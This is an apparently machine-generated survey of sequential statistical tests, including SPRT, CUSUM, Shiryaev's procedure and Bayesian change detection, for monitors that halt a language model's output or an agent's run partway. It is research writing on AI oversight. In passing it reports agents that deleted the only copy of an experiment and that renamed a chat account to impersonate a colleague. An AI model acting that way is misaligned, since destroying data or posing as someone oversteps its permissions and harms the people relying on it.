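# Sequential change-point methods for detecting when a language model's output is going wrong

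## The problem of stopping a language model's output partway

Sequential statistical methods process measurements as they arrive and raise an alarm once the evidence is strong enough. Factories use them to catch a machine drifting out of tolerance. The best-known ones, the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) and the cumulative-sum procedure (CUSUM), date from the 1940s and 1950s. Researchers now apply them, and newer related methods, to text that a language model is still writing and to tasks that an AI agent is still carrying out. They use scores for the unfinished work as the measurements, hoping to stop bad output early without interrupting much good output.

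### How the output comes about

A language model assigns a probability to each token, a word or a fragment of one, that could come next in a text. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example that begins "So long and thanks for". The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08, and the software draws one of these at random in proportion to the probabilities. If it draws "all", it adds the word to the text and runs the model again, which now gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The software repeats these steps until it draws a special token that marks the end.

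Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, writes one pass of the loop as a single line, here with simpler symbols:

$$x_{t+1} \sim \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{W h_t + b}{\tau}\right)$$

The hidden state $h_t$ is a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, that the network computes from the text so far. The weights $W$ and $b$ turn $h_t$ into one number for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those numbers into probabilities. The temperature $\tau$ sets how random the choice of the next token is.

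Each token is a random draw, so the same half-finished answer can end well on one run and badly on another, and a monitor can at most assign a probability to each outcome. The model also computes each new token from its own earlier ones, so a false statement, once written, becomes part of the input for everything after it.

An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. It writes a command, other software executes it, and the result goes back into the model's input. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) treats each step as a thought, an action and an observation, and the runs it collects have up to 200 steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) adds the state of the world to the sequence, since an agent's actions change files, accounts and databases as well as its own text. A trajectory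 is the whole sequence, whether of tokens, reasoning steps or actions with their results, and a prefix is the part produced so far.

A trajectory is different from its outcome. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that ends by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

### What a monitor can read

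At step $t$ a monitor can use only the prefix and whatever software can compute from it. For predicting how the attempt will end, the most informative thing to compute is a value estimate, which is a learned estimate of the probability that the prefix will end in success. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) describes the usual way to get training data for one. The model finishes a prefix $N$ times, and the training target is $K/N$, where $K$ is the number of continuations that reach the right answer. Six successes in eight continuations give 0.75. This target is rough (if the true probability is one half, eight continuations give a standard error of about 0.18), and it depends on the model as well as the prefix, because a stronger model might rescue a beginning that a weaker one would not. *AgentPRM* (2025) applies the same idea to agents,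 estimating the probability of success after a given action in a given state.

A separate model that scores the monitored model's output is a verifier, and a verifier trained to score each step of a solution is a process reward model (PRM). A footnote in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes PRMs that estimate the chance of eventual success from those, including the paper's own, that estimate whether a step is correct. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) applies the correctness definition strictly, so a prefix is wrong from its first error onward, whatever follows. The chance of reaching a right final answer, by contrast, can rise again if the model corrects an algebra mistake, even though the prefix is still labeled wrong.

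A risk estimate is a learned estimate of the probability that a prefix is, or will become, wrong or harmful. Many of these estimates come from safeguard models, which are language models trained to classify text against a list of hazards. Safeguard models take a lot of compute because a second model has to run beside the first. A probe takes much less. It is a small classifier that takes the monitored model's activations as input, and in its simplest form it multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) explain in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that the model computes its activations anyway, so the only extra computation is the probe itself.

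The signal that takes the least computation is the token log-probability, the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token it then produced. It is zero for a token with probability one and negative otherwise. In the textbook example "So long and thanks for", the next token "all" scores about −0.8 and "that" about −2.5, yet "So long and thanks for that" is good English. A low log-probability marks an unlikely choice, which may or may not be a wrong one.

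The choice of score also affects how often a monitor can update. Text classifiers typically check a stream in chunks, whereas a probe can score every token, as Khatri (2026) describes in *Undercurrent*, a software library for running probes on live traffic. Even then, the output may stop slightly late. vLLM, a common program for serving a model to many users, cannot end a request until the next pass of its loop, so the model usually produces at least one more token after the alarm.

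### A change, or a forecast of the ending

Suppose a model is summarising a company's annual report. The first 59 tokens match the report. At token 60 the model writes that profits rose, when in the report they fell, and the rest of the summary explains the rise. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) defines the onset as the first token that an annotator labels as hallucinated, and sets it to infinity for a text with no hallucinated tokens. In this example, a good monitor raises no alarm during the first 59 tokens and then raises one as soon as possible.

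Suppose a coding agent is given a bug of a kind that it fixes in one attempt out of ten. It opens some files, writes a plausible patch, runs tests that happen not to exercise the bug, and submits. The attempt fails. No one can identify a step where it went wrong, because the chance of success was about 0.1 before the first action and stayed roughly there. This trajectory contains no change for a detector to find, but a forecast made at the start could have correctly predicted the failure.

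Confusing whether a run has gone wrong with whether it will fail leads to bad monitors, because the two questions can have opposite answers, or only one may have a clear answer. The agents that Rahman and colleagues examined still solved the task in 30.5% of runs after a first mistake, so stopping at every mistake would have ended many runs that went on to succeed. About 43% of the failed runs had no single turning point to detect. They also describe an agent that ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The run counted as solved, so even a perfect forecast of that result would have given no warning about the deletion.

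Designers therefore have to choose whether a monitor should judge the final outcome or look for failures along the way. In *Sentry* (2026), a system that helps agents recover from failures mid-task, the monitor checks only whether the recent steps contain a failure, and its instructions include the line "Do not judge final task success". The choice also affects which statistical method fits, since CUSUM suits a change at an unknown moment and the SPRT suits sequences that differ from the first step onward.

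### What an alarm can do, and why it should come early

After an alarm, an operator can halt the output, pass it to a stronger verifier or call in a person (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026, *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*). The operator can also restart from the prompt or roll back to an earlier step. Rollback often restores only the agent's own state. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner a question over the company chat. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", wrote to someone else, and waited 81 turns for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would not have changed the account's name back.

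That is one reason to want early alarms, because an alarm before the renaming is worth more than any alarm after it. Another is money, since each further step of a doomed attempt costs about as much as a step of a good one. When text is streamed, the user also reads it as it arrives. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a classifier for streamed responses, addresses the problem that a check at the end may come after the user has seen the harmful part, while holding back the entire response until the check is done defeats the purpose of streaming. A monitor can instead run alongside the model and keep the next token from reaching the user, provided it decides before that token is due (*Predict, Don't React*, 2026).

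However, a monitor that must decide sooner has less evidence to use. An answer that opens with how a poison acts on the body may turn into a recipe or into first-aid advice, and after ten tokens there may be no way to tell which.

### How to measure a monitor

The false-alarm rate is the share of good trajectories on which the monitor ever raises an alarm, and power is the share of bad trajectories on which it does. A more sensitive threshold raises both, so a power figure means little without the matching false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common bad trajectories are. If 50 trajectories in 1,000 are bad, a monitor with 80% power and a 10% false-alarm rate raises 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones.

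Detection delay is the number of tokens or steps between onset and alarm. When nobody has labelled an onset, researchers report the fraction of the trajectory that had passed before the alarm. This fraction does not measure delay, because an alarm halfway through may be immediate or very late, depending on when the trouble began. Schirmer and colleagues average this fraction over the bad trajectories that the monitor caught. A monitor that catches only the blatant cases can look fast on this measure, so delay should be reported together with power. Power also counts alarms that come too soon. An alarm at token 20 of the faulty summary counts towards power because the trajectory is bad, even though nothing was wrong yet.

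Average run length is the mean number of good tokens or steps before a false alarm. It comes from settings with an endless stream, such as a production line, and it describes the false-alarm rate per token rather than per trajectory.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a score before anyone has set a threshold. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it for a score $S$ that runs higher for bad cases:

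$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Pr(S_{\mathrm{bad}} > S_{\mathrm{good}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S_{\mathrm{bad}} = S_{\mathrm{good}})$$

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is how often a randomly chosen bad case scores above a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For a value estimate, which should be higher for good cases, it is how often the good case scores above the bad one.

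When tasks differ in difficulty, AUC can overstate how well a score detects that an attempt is going wrong. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of attempts at one task and 50% at another, with equally many attempts at each, and a score depends only on which task it is. The score's AUC is about 0.74, even though it contains no information about how a particular attempt is going. Its within-task AUC, which compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, is 0.5. The score is useful for deciding whether to send the agent a task at all, but not for deciding whether to stop an attempt and try again.

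A high AUC also doesn't show that the score is accurate as a probability. Probability calibration means that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the prefixes with a value estimate of 0.7 go on to succeed. Many papers also use "calibration" to mean setting an alarm threshold on held-out data, which is a separate task. A score that ranks prefixes well can work for this even if its probabilities are poorly calibrated.

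### False alarms add up over repeated checks

A monitor that checks a trajectory many times has many chances to be wrong about it. If each check on good output raises a false alarm with probability $p$, and the checks are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in $n$ checks is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

since $(1-p)^n$ is the probability that every check stays silent. Gao gives the values for 5% per check up to 20 checks, and the same formula supplies the others.

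| Checks on good output | 5% per check | 1% per check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 18.2% |
| 120 | 99.8% | 70.1% |

The length in the last row is about that of a short answer. A false-alarm rate of 1% per token, which corresponds to an average run length of 100 tokens, would interrupt about 70% of clean 120-token answers. Itkin notes that a 1% rate per document of this length requires a rate near one in 10,000 per token.

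Real checks are not independent. The prefix at token 81 is the prefix at token 80 with one token added, so the two scores tend to be close, and false alarms cluster in a few trajectories instead of spreading over many. The true rate is therefore usually below the one in the table. Without any assumption about dependence, Gao's bounds show only that the rate over $n$ checks lies between $p$ and $np$ (or 1, if $np$ exceeds 1). At 1% per token and 120 tokens, the rate could be anywhere from 1% to 100%, so a per-token rate alone does not determine how many users a monitor will interrupt.

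The unit over which false alarms are counted can also be larger than a trajectory. An agent may try a task ten times before handing over a result, and if a person has to review the task whenever any attempt sets off an alarm, a 5% false-alarm rate per attempt can become 40% per task. Whether a unit is flagged depends on its most suspicious score, because a single score over the threshold is enough to set off an alarm.

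## The classical tests: SPRT, CUSUM and Bayesian change detection

The classical sequential tests all combine successive scores through their log-likelihood ratios. A monitor that compares each score with a fixed threshold ignores earlier scores, so it stops the output after one score just above the threshold but does nothing after ten in a row just below it.

### Evidence from one score

Let $p_0(x)$ be the probability of a score $x$ on good output, and $p_1(x)$ its probability on bad output. The log-likelihood ratio of the score at step $t$ is

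$$\ell_t = \ln\frac{p_1(x_t)}{p_0(x_t)}$$

The log-likelihood ratio $\ell$ is positive when the score is more typical of bad output and negative when it is more typical of good output. If a crude monitor flags 10% of the steps in good trajectories and 40% in bad ones, a flag is four times as probable on bad output, so $\ell$ is ln 4, or 1.39. A step without a flag has a ratio of 0.6/0.9, so $\ell$ is −0.41. If the steps are independent, the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the ratios multiply and their logarithms add.

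The average of $\ell$ on bad output is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D(p_1\|p_0)$, measured in nats. For this monitor it is 0.4 × 1.39 − 0.6 × 0.41, or about 0.31 nats per step. This is the average evidence from a bad step, and it limits how quickly any test can detect bad output.

### The SPRT: two hypotheses and two boundaries

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test decides between two fixed hypotheses, that every step comes from $p_0$ or that every step comes from $p_1$. It keeps a running product $\Lambda_t$ of the likelihood ratios. The test classifies the sequence as bad if $\Lambda_t$ reaches an upper boundary $A$ and as good if $\Lambda_t$ falls to a lower boundary $B$. Otherwise it continues to the next step.

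The boundaries follow from the error rates. Write $\alpha$ for the probability of a false alarm and $\beta$ for the probability of a miss. Any sequence that ends at the upper boundary is at least $A$ times as probable under the bad hypothesis as under the good one. Summing over all such sequences gives $1-\beta \ge A\alpha$, and the same argument at the lower boundary gives $\beta \le B(1-\alpha)$. Wald treated both as equalities, which is accurate when the product does not jump far past a boundary:

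$$A = \frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}, \qquad B = \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.10$, the test stops when the ratio reaches 18 or falls to about 0.105. For the flagging monitor, two flags in a row give a ratio of 16, and a third raises it to 64, which ends the test. Six steps without a flag give 0.088, which ends the test in favor of the null hypothesis. By Wald's approximation, the test takes eight or nine steps on average, whereas a test with a fixed number of steps needs 18 for the same error rates. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average under either hypothesis, provided that the observations are independent and identically distributed.

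Some of the clearest applications to language models treat each complete output as one observation. *CONSOL* (Lee, Qi and colleagues, 2025) samples a model's answers to the same question repeatedly and stops once one answer dominates. An answer counts as 1 if it matches the most common answer so far and 0 if it matches the runner-up. In the paper's worked example, the null hypothesis is that the two are equally common, and the alternative is that the leader has a 60% share. Each vote for the leader then multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1.2 and each vote for the runner-up multiplies it by 0.8, so 16 straight votes for the leader would raise it above 18.

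The experiments use an alternative of 50.01% instead of 60%. Each vote then multiplies the ratio by only 1.0002, so reaching 18 would take more than 14,000 unanimous answers. Lee and colleagues avoid this by setting $\beta$ close to $1-\alpha$, which puts both of Wald's boundaries close to 1. The test's power against an alternative of 50.01% is then barely higher than its false-alarm rate, and in practice it stops when one answer leads by a few votes. That is often enough, because the leading answer usually leads by a wide margin. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, OpenAI's o3-mini at medium effort scored 90% with this rule, the same as with 40 answers per question, and used 85% fewer tokens.

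*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applies the SPRT to repeated runs of an agent to test whether a new version is worse than the old one. A fixed design needs about 100 runs per scenario to detect a drop of ten percentage points in the success rate, and the sequential test cut the number of runs by 78%. *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (2026) also accumulates a log-likelihood ratio across complete answers.

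Testing across finished answers is easier than testing inside one, because separate answers to the same prompt are independent draws and a tester who needs more evidence can sample another. Tokens within an answer depend on each other, and the tester can't collect more once the answer ends. The two kinds of test also support different conclusions. Lee and colleagues test whether the model is consistent, but a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

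The SPRT also has trouble with errors that start late in a single output. In the earlier company summary example, the first 59 tokens are right and token 60 is wrong. Suppose that each right token adds −1 to the log-ratio and each wrong one adds +1. The sum passes the lower boundary, ln 0.105 (about −2.25), at the third token, so the test declares the output "good" and ends 57 tokens before the error. Removing the lower boundary would not fix this, because the sum would be −59 when the error began and would need 62 wrong tokens to rise above the upper boundary, ln 18.

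### CUSUM: a change at an unknown moment

E. S. Page's cumulative-sum procedure of 1954 allows the change to come at any step. If the onset were known to be step $k$, the evidence for it would be the sum of the log-likelihood ratios from $k$ to now. Since the onset is unknown, CUSUM takes the largest of these sums over all possible onsets. One line of arithmetic per step computes it:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ell_t)$$

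The monitor raises an alarm when $S_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. Whenever the sum would go negative, the steps so far look more like good output than bad, so CUSUM resets it to zero. As a result, 59 good tokens can't build up a negative sum that would delay the alarm if the output goes wrong at the sixtieth.

Suppose a classifier gives six tokens the risk scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and the last three tokens are wrong. Each score applies only to its own token. The log-odds of a score $r$ are $\ln(r/(1-r))$. They average −1.93 over the good tokens and 0.88 over the bad ones, and the midpoint of these averages is about −0.52. In real use, the averages would come from labelled training data, not from the text being tested. Subtracting the midpoint from each log-odds value gives an increment that is usually negative on good tokens and positive on bad ones.

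| Token | Risk score | Log-odds | Increment | Plain running sum | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −2.20 | −1.67 | −1.67 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −1.39 | −0.86 | −2.54 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −2.20 | −1.67 | −4.21 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.93 | −3.28 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 1.37 | −1.91 | 2.30 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 1.39 | 1.91 | 0.00 | 4.21 |

With a threshold of 4, CUSUM raises the alarm on the third bad token, two tokens after the onset, when the plain sum has only just returned to zero.

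If the increments are true log-likelihood ratios, a threshold $h$ guarantees an average run length of at least $e^h$ tokens between false alarms. A threshold of 4 guarantees an average of only about 55 tokens, and a guarantee of 10,000 needs a threshold of about 9.2. Song (2026), in *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data*, points out that a monitor with a long average run length can still be certain to raise a false alarm eventually. This is true, for example, of independent checks that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm. Controlling the probability of ever raising a false alarm requires a different method, such as an e-process.

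### The shortest possible delay

Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that the delay of any detector has a floor. If the average run length is at least $\gamma$, then for large $\gamma$

$$\text{delay} \;\ge\; \frac{\ln \gamma}{D(p_1\|p_0)}$$

A detector that rarely raises false alarms has to wait for about $\ln\gamma$ nats of evidence, and each bad token supplies $D$ nats on average, so the minimum delay is about $\ln\gamma / D$ tokens. At an average run length of 100, the flagging monitor, with 0.31 nats per step, would need about 15 steps. Itkin estimates 3.5 nats per token for a set of 33 features that includes text statistics and token log-probabilities, which gives a minimum delay of 1.3 tokens. Another estimator of the divergence gives 2.8 nats and a minimum of 1.6 tokens. Raising the average run length from 100 to 10,000 only doubles the minimum delay, because the delay grows with the logarithm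 of the run length. Halving the evidence per token also doubles it.

Lorden's measure of delay is the worst case over both the time of the change and the observations before it. Among all rules with the same average run length, CUSUM has the smallest delay by this measure. Moustakides proved this exact result in 1986 and Ritov proved it again in 1990, as Moustakides's *Sequential change detection revisited* (2008) recounts. The theorem assumes that the observations are independent, that they follow one distribution before the change and one other after it, and that the designer knows both distributions, but language satisfies none of these conditions exactly.

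### Shiryaev's test: starting from how rare onsets are

CUSUM makes no assumption about when the change will come. Albert Shiryaev's method, from the early 1960s, assumes that at each step a good sequence turns bad with a fixed probability $\rho$, and it computes the probability that the change has already happened. The update is shortest in terms of odds. If $O_{t-1}$ are the odds after the previous step, then

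$$O_t = e^{\ell_t}\,\frac{O_{t-1}+\rho}{1-\rho}$$

The fraction allows for a change at the current step, and the factor $e^{\ell_t}$ updates the odds using the new score. The monitor raises an alarm when the probability that a change has occurred, $O_t/(1+O_t)$, passes a threshold.

Itkin estimated $\rho$ from RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which people marked the hallucinated passages. A good token was followed by a hallucinated one with probability 0.0044, so the odds of an onset at the first token are 1 to 226. That token's score must be 226 times as probable on hallucinated text as on good text to make an onset as likely as not, and about 2,000 times as probable for 90% confidence. A token with a log-likelihood ratio of 3.5 nats, or a likelihood ratio of 33, raises the probability from 0.4% to only 13%, and a second such token raises it to 83%.

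Even when an onset is unlikely at any given token, the probability adds up over a long answer. If the scores carried no information, the recursion would still put the probability of an onset at 41% by token 120. A detector with $\rho$ set too high will therefore stop long answers mainly because they are long.

Shiryaev proved that raising an alarm when this probability crosses a threshold gives the smallest average delay for a given probability of alarming too early. The theorem requires a known and constant $\rho$, known distributions before and after the change, and independent observations within each. Its false-alarm probability is the share of all trajectories in which the alarm comes before the onset. This includes trajectories that go wrong later, so it differs from the false-alarm rate used for monitors.

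When $\rho$ is very small, $O_t/\rho$ follows a simpler recursion, $R_t = e^{\ell_t}(1+R_{t-1})$, called the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure. It adds up the evidence over all possible onsets, whereas CUSUM uses only the onset with the strongest evidence. Moshe Pollak showed in 1985 that, as the average run length grows, a version of this procedure comes close to the smallest possible delay, under a slightly different definition of delay from Lorden's.

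### The run-length method, and where researchers have used it

Both CUSUM and Shiryaev's test need to know what bad output looks like. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, avoid this by tracking the run length, the time since the last change. At each step the run either grows by one or drops to zero. The algorithm keeps a probability for every possible run length and updates it with a product of three factors, which *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) sets out:

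$$P(r_t, x_{1:t}) = \sum_{r_{t-1}} P(r_t \mid r_{t-1})\; p(x_t \mid r_t, x_{1:t-1})\; P(r_{t-1}, x_{1:t-1})$$

Here $r_t$ is the number of earlier scores in the same run as $x_t$. The first factor is the probability that the run continues or breaks. The second is how well the run's earlier scores predict the new one, and the third is the result of the previous step. The list of run lengths grows by one at every step, so implementations usually drop the improbable ones.

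For example, a text's log-odds scores might average −1.9 over 50 tokens, with a standard deviation of 1, and then jump to 0.9. If the designer knows only that the average score of a new run will probably lie within a few units of zero (a normal distribution with standard deviation 3), the first high score is 14 times as probable under a new run as under the old one. With Itkin's onset rate, the probability of a change is then about 6%, and a second high score raises it to about 65%. If the designer knew that bad tokens average 0.9, the likelihood ratio for the first high score would be 47, so not knowing the bad distribution reduces the ratio by more than two-thirds.

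The method also reacts to changes of any kind, including harmless ones. It may begin a new run of scores when an agent switches from reading files to editing them, or when an agent recovers from a mistake. The standard version assumes that the data within a run are independent and identically distributed, as *Unsupervised Change Point Detection for heterogeneous sensor signals* (2023) notes.

No published study appears to run this recursion on the scores of a text while a model is writing it. *Bagel* (2026) is a faster algorithm for Bayesian online detection, but its example uses traffic on Microsoft's Azure servers, where it finds changes in how many tokens models generate over several days, not in what they write.

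The closest work on the text itself analyzes responses after they are finished. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) went through a GPT-3.5 response token by token and sampled 30 continuations from every likely alternative at each position. They tallied the final answers at each token and fitted a Bayesian model to estimate how many abrupt changes the series contained. For one question about an actress, the right name was the most common final answer in continuations sampled before token 34. At that token the response named the wrong actress, and nearly all continuations from then on repeated the error.

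This analysis uses about a million tokens per response and needs the finished text, so it cannot serve as an alarm. It does give evidence of how often responses contain a change. With 30 questions per task, the analysis found at least one change in 63% of responses to a puzzle about the last letters of names, 43% on a general knowledge test, 27% on school mathematics and none on a coin-flip task. In six of the seven tasks, most responses had no abrupt change. Usually the language model had favoured one answer from beginning to end, whether right or wrong.

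In a follow-up, *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) sampled up to 1,000 continuations per position from two models with 8 billion parameters each. With so many samples, most of the jumps disappeared, leaving smooth curves with a few sharp forks. Value estimates based on a handful of continuations will therefore show many changes that are only sampling error. Checking too few positions, on the other hand, can miss real changes. At 30 continuations per position, checking every 16 tokens instead of every 4 more than doubled the error near the forks. The researchers locate the forks with a non-Bayesian search, again over completed responses.

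### Replacing the true ratio with a learned score

Nobody can write down $p_0$ and $p_1$ for a language model's output, but a classifier can estimate their ratio. If it gives a token the probability $r$ of being bad, and a fraction $b$ of its training tokens were bad, then Bayes' rule says

$$\ln\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)} = \ln\frac{r}{1-r} - \ln\frac{b}{1-b}$$

The second term can determine whether a score is evidence for or against a hallucination. In RAGTruth's test set, about 4% of the tokens are hallucinated. If a classifier's probabilities match this base rate, a risk of 0.1 is evidence of a hallucination, since it is more than twice the base rate. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of good and bad tokens, the same 0.1 is strong evidence that the token is fine. Subtracting the midpoint of the two average log-odds, as in the table above, centres the score without relying on the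 base rate or on well-calibrated probabilities.

*DeepLLR-CUSUM* takes this approach with telemetry from computer systems, feeding CUSUM log-likelihood ratios from a small neural network. It detected changes in an average of 1.2 to 1.3 samples, compared with 28 to 55 for CUSUM on the errors of a forecasting network.

A learned score is never exactly the true ratio, and Itkin derives what the difference costs. Let $Y$ be the increment that goes into CUSUM, negative on average over good tokens and positive on average over bad ones. Write $E_0$ and $E_1$ for averages over good and bad tokens. There is one positive number $\omega$ for which $E_0[e^{\omega Y}] = 1$. If the increments are independent and the threshold $h$ is large, the average run length is about $e^{\omega h}$. After the onset the sum climbs by $E_1[Y]$ per token, so the delay is about $h/E_1[Y]$. Eliminating $h$ gives

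$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln(\text{average run length})}{I}, \qquad I = \omega\, E_1[Y]$$

This is Lorden's floor with the information rate $I$ of the score in place of the divergence $D$. The rate can never exceed $D$, and the proof takes a few lines. Rewrite the average over good tokens as an average over bad ones, and use the fact that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms:

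$$0 = \ln E_0[e^{\omega Y}] = \ln E_1\!\left[e^{\omega Y}\frac{p_0}{p_1}\right] \ge E_1[\omega Y] - E_1\!\left[\ln\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right] = I - D$$

Equality holds only if $\omega Y$ is the true log-likelihood ratio.

For Itkin's best score $I$ is 0.78 nats per token, against an estimated 3.5 nats in the features, so the predicted delay at an average run length of 100 is 5.9 tokens instead of 1.3. (The delay actually measured was longer still, at 11.5 tokens among the onsets that the detector caught.)

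By this formula, rescaling a score is also useless here, because dividing every log-odds value by 2 halves $E_1[Y]$ and doubles $\omega$, so $I$ stays the same. Halving all the increments and the threshold produces the same alarms at the same tokens. Reshaping the score can help because it changes the relative sizes of the increments, but when Itkin fitted the best increasing curve from scores to labels, the rate rose only from 0.78 to 0.87.

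Shifting the score does matter. Suppose that the log-odds are normally distributed with means $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ and a common standard deviation $\sigma$, and that CUSUM subtracts a reference value $k$. Then

$$I = \frac{2(k-\mu_0)(\mu_1-k)}{\sigma^2}$$

which is largest when $k$ is the midpoint. If the two means are two standard deviations apart, the rate is 2 nats and the delay at an average run length of 100 is about 2.3 tokens. If they are one standard deviation apart, the rate falls to 0.5 nats and the delay rises to 9.2 tokens. The corresponding AUCs are 0.92 and 0.76, so a fairly modest loss in ranking quality can make a detector four times slower.

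A score can also have a rate of zero. One example is the token log-probability minus its expected value, which software can compute from the model's own probabilities. *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding* (2026) shows that this score averages zero at every token, whatever the model is writing. The software draws each token from the same distribution that defines the expected value, so the cumulative sum has no upward drift after the onset, even if the model is writing confident falsehoods.

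Repetition loops are an extreme case, because a model that repeats a phrase forever may give each repeated token a probability near one. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore builds its score mainly from a direct measure of repetition, with a smaller weight on sudden rises in the model's uncertainty. More generally, Song proves that if a score has the same distribution before and after a change, no test that uses only that score can detect the change with more power than its false-alarm rate.

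### Two ways that language breaks the assumptions

Scores for neighbouring tokens are not independent, and a test that ignores this can raise far too many false alarms. Song simulated sequences of 120 values, each correlated at 0.5 with the one before, and a test designed for a 5% false-positive rate found a change in 49% of the sequences that had none. Setting the threshold by shuffling the data in blocks of 20 lowered that rate to 4.5%, but the test then detected only 22% of real changes. With blocks of 5 it detected 70%, with a false-positive rate of 10%. Song tested complete sequences, but an online monitor that sets its threshold as if the scores were independent has the same flaw.

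In principle, these tests can handle dependent scores by comparing how probable each score is, given everything before it, under the good and the bad hypothesis. The ratios still multiply, and Wald's argument for the boundaries still holds. For monitoring a deployed system from one interaction to the next, Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, recommends defining a change in the same way, as a change in the conditional distribution given the past. The formulas for delay are harder to adapt. Itkin's score has a correlation of 0.94 between neighbouring tokens. The formula for independent scores predicts a delay of 5.9 tokens and the standard correction for dependence predicts 126, but the observed delay was 11.5. The correction applies to delays much longer than the stretch over which scores stay correlated, which is about 22 tokens here.

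Errors can also end before enough evidence accumulates to raise an alarm. The classical theory assumes that a fault persists until someone repairs it. In RAGTruth, a hallucinated token is followed by another with probability 0.907, so a hallucinated passage averages about 11 tokens and about half last 7 tokens or fewer. With an average run length of 10,000, which keeps false alarms near 1% of short answers, and Itkin's rate of 0.78 nats per token, the formula gives a delay of about 12 tokens. Only a third of hallucinated passages last that long. Once the passage ends, the increments turn negative again and CUSUM drifts back towards zero, even though the output already contains the false claim.

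An agent may do harm in a single step, such as deleting the only copy of an experiment. CUSUM then has no evidence from other steps to add up, so it raises an alarm only if that step's score is high enough by itself. In this case CUSUM is equivalent to a threshold on single scores.

### Why a value estimate should not be summed

The tests above add up scores, assuming that each score brings new evidence. The risk scores in the CUSUM example did, since each concerned only its own token. Value estimates and risk estimates for a prefix are different because each already takes the whole prefix into account.

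Suppose token 10 contains a suspicious claim worth 1 nat of evidence and the next nine tokens are neutral. An accurate risk estimate rises by 1 in log-odds at token 10 and stays there. A monitor that sums the estimate's excess over its starting level gets 1, then 2, then 3, and reaches a threshold of 4 at token 13, though nothing suspicious has happened since token 10. Evidence from step $i$ enters the sum again at every later step, so the sum gives the most weight to the oldest evidence. Setting a higher threshold on held-out data can restore the false-alarm rate but not the proper weights. Itkin's recurrent network also carries information forward from earlier tokens. Adding an explicit CUSUM to it shortened the delay by about two tokens compared with a plain threshold, but caught slightly fewer onsets.

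The change in the log-odds from one step to the next is the right quantity to add. By Bayes' rule, for an accurate value estimate $v_t$,

$$\ln\frac{1-v_t}{v_t} - \ln\frac{1-v_{t-1}}{v_{t-1}} = \ln\frac{P(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1},\ \text{failure})}{P(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1},\ \text{success})}$$

where $x_t$ is now everything the estimate takes in at step $t$. The right-hand side is a log-likelihood ratio that already allows for dependence on the past. Adding these changes up gives the current log-odds minus the starting ones, because all the terms in between cancel. An SPRT on whether the attempt will fail therefore reduces to two thresholds on the current value estimate. For an agent that starts with an even chance of success, the upper boundary of 18 corresponds to a value estimate of 1/19, or about 0.05. For one that starts at 90%, it corresponds to about 0.33.

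The CUSUM statistic for the same changes is the drop in log-odds from the highest value estimate so far to the current one. A fall from 0.8 to 0.3 gives 2.2. For the coding agent whose chance of success is 0.1 from start to finish, the statistic stays at zero, so only a threshold on the value estimate itself can raise an alarm.

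## How a learned score can carry a false-alarm guarantee

A monitor that forecasts failure can use a simple threshold on its value estimate. The hard part is setting the threshold so that the monitor interrupts at most a chosen share $\alpha$ of good trajectories, however often it checks each one. Probability theory gives the threshold if the score is exact, and otherwise it can be set using held-out data.

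### Evidence that starts at one

A hypothetical gambler starts with one unit of money and bets at each step that the trajectory is bad. Under the null hypothesis that the trajectory is good, the bets are fair, so no betting strategy or stopping rule gives the gambler an expected profit. The gambler's wealth is an e-process, a measure of evidence that is never negative and whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most one no matter when the gambler stops.

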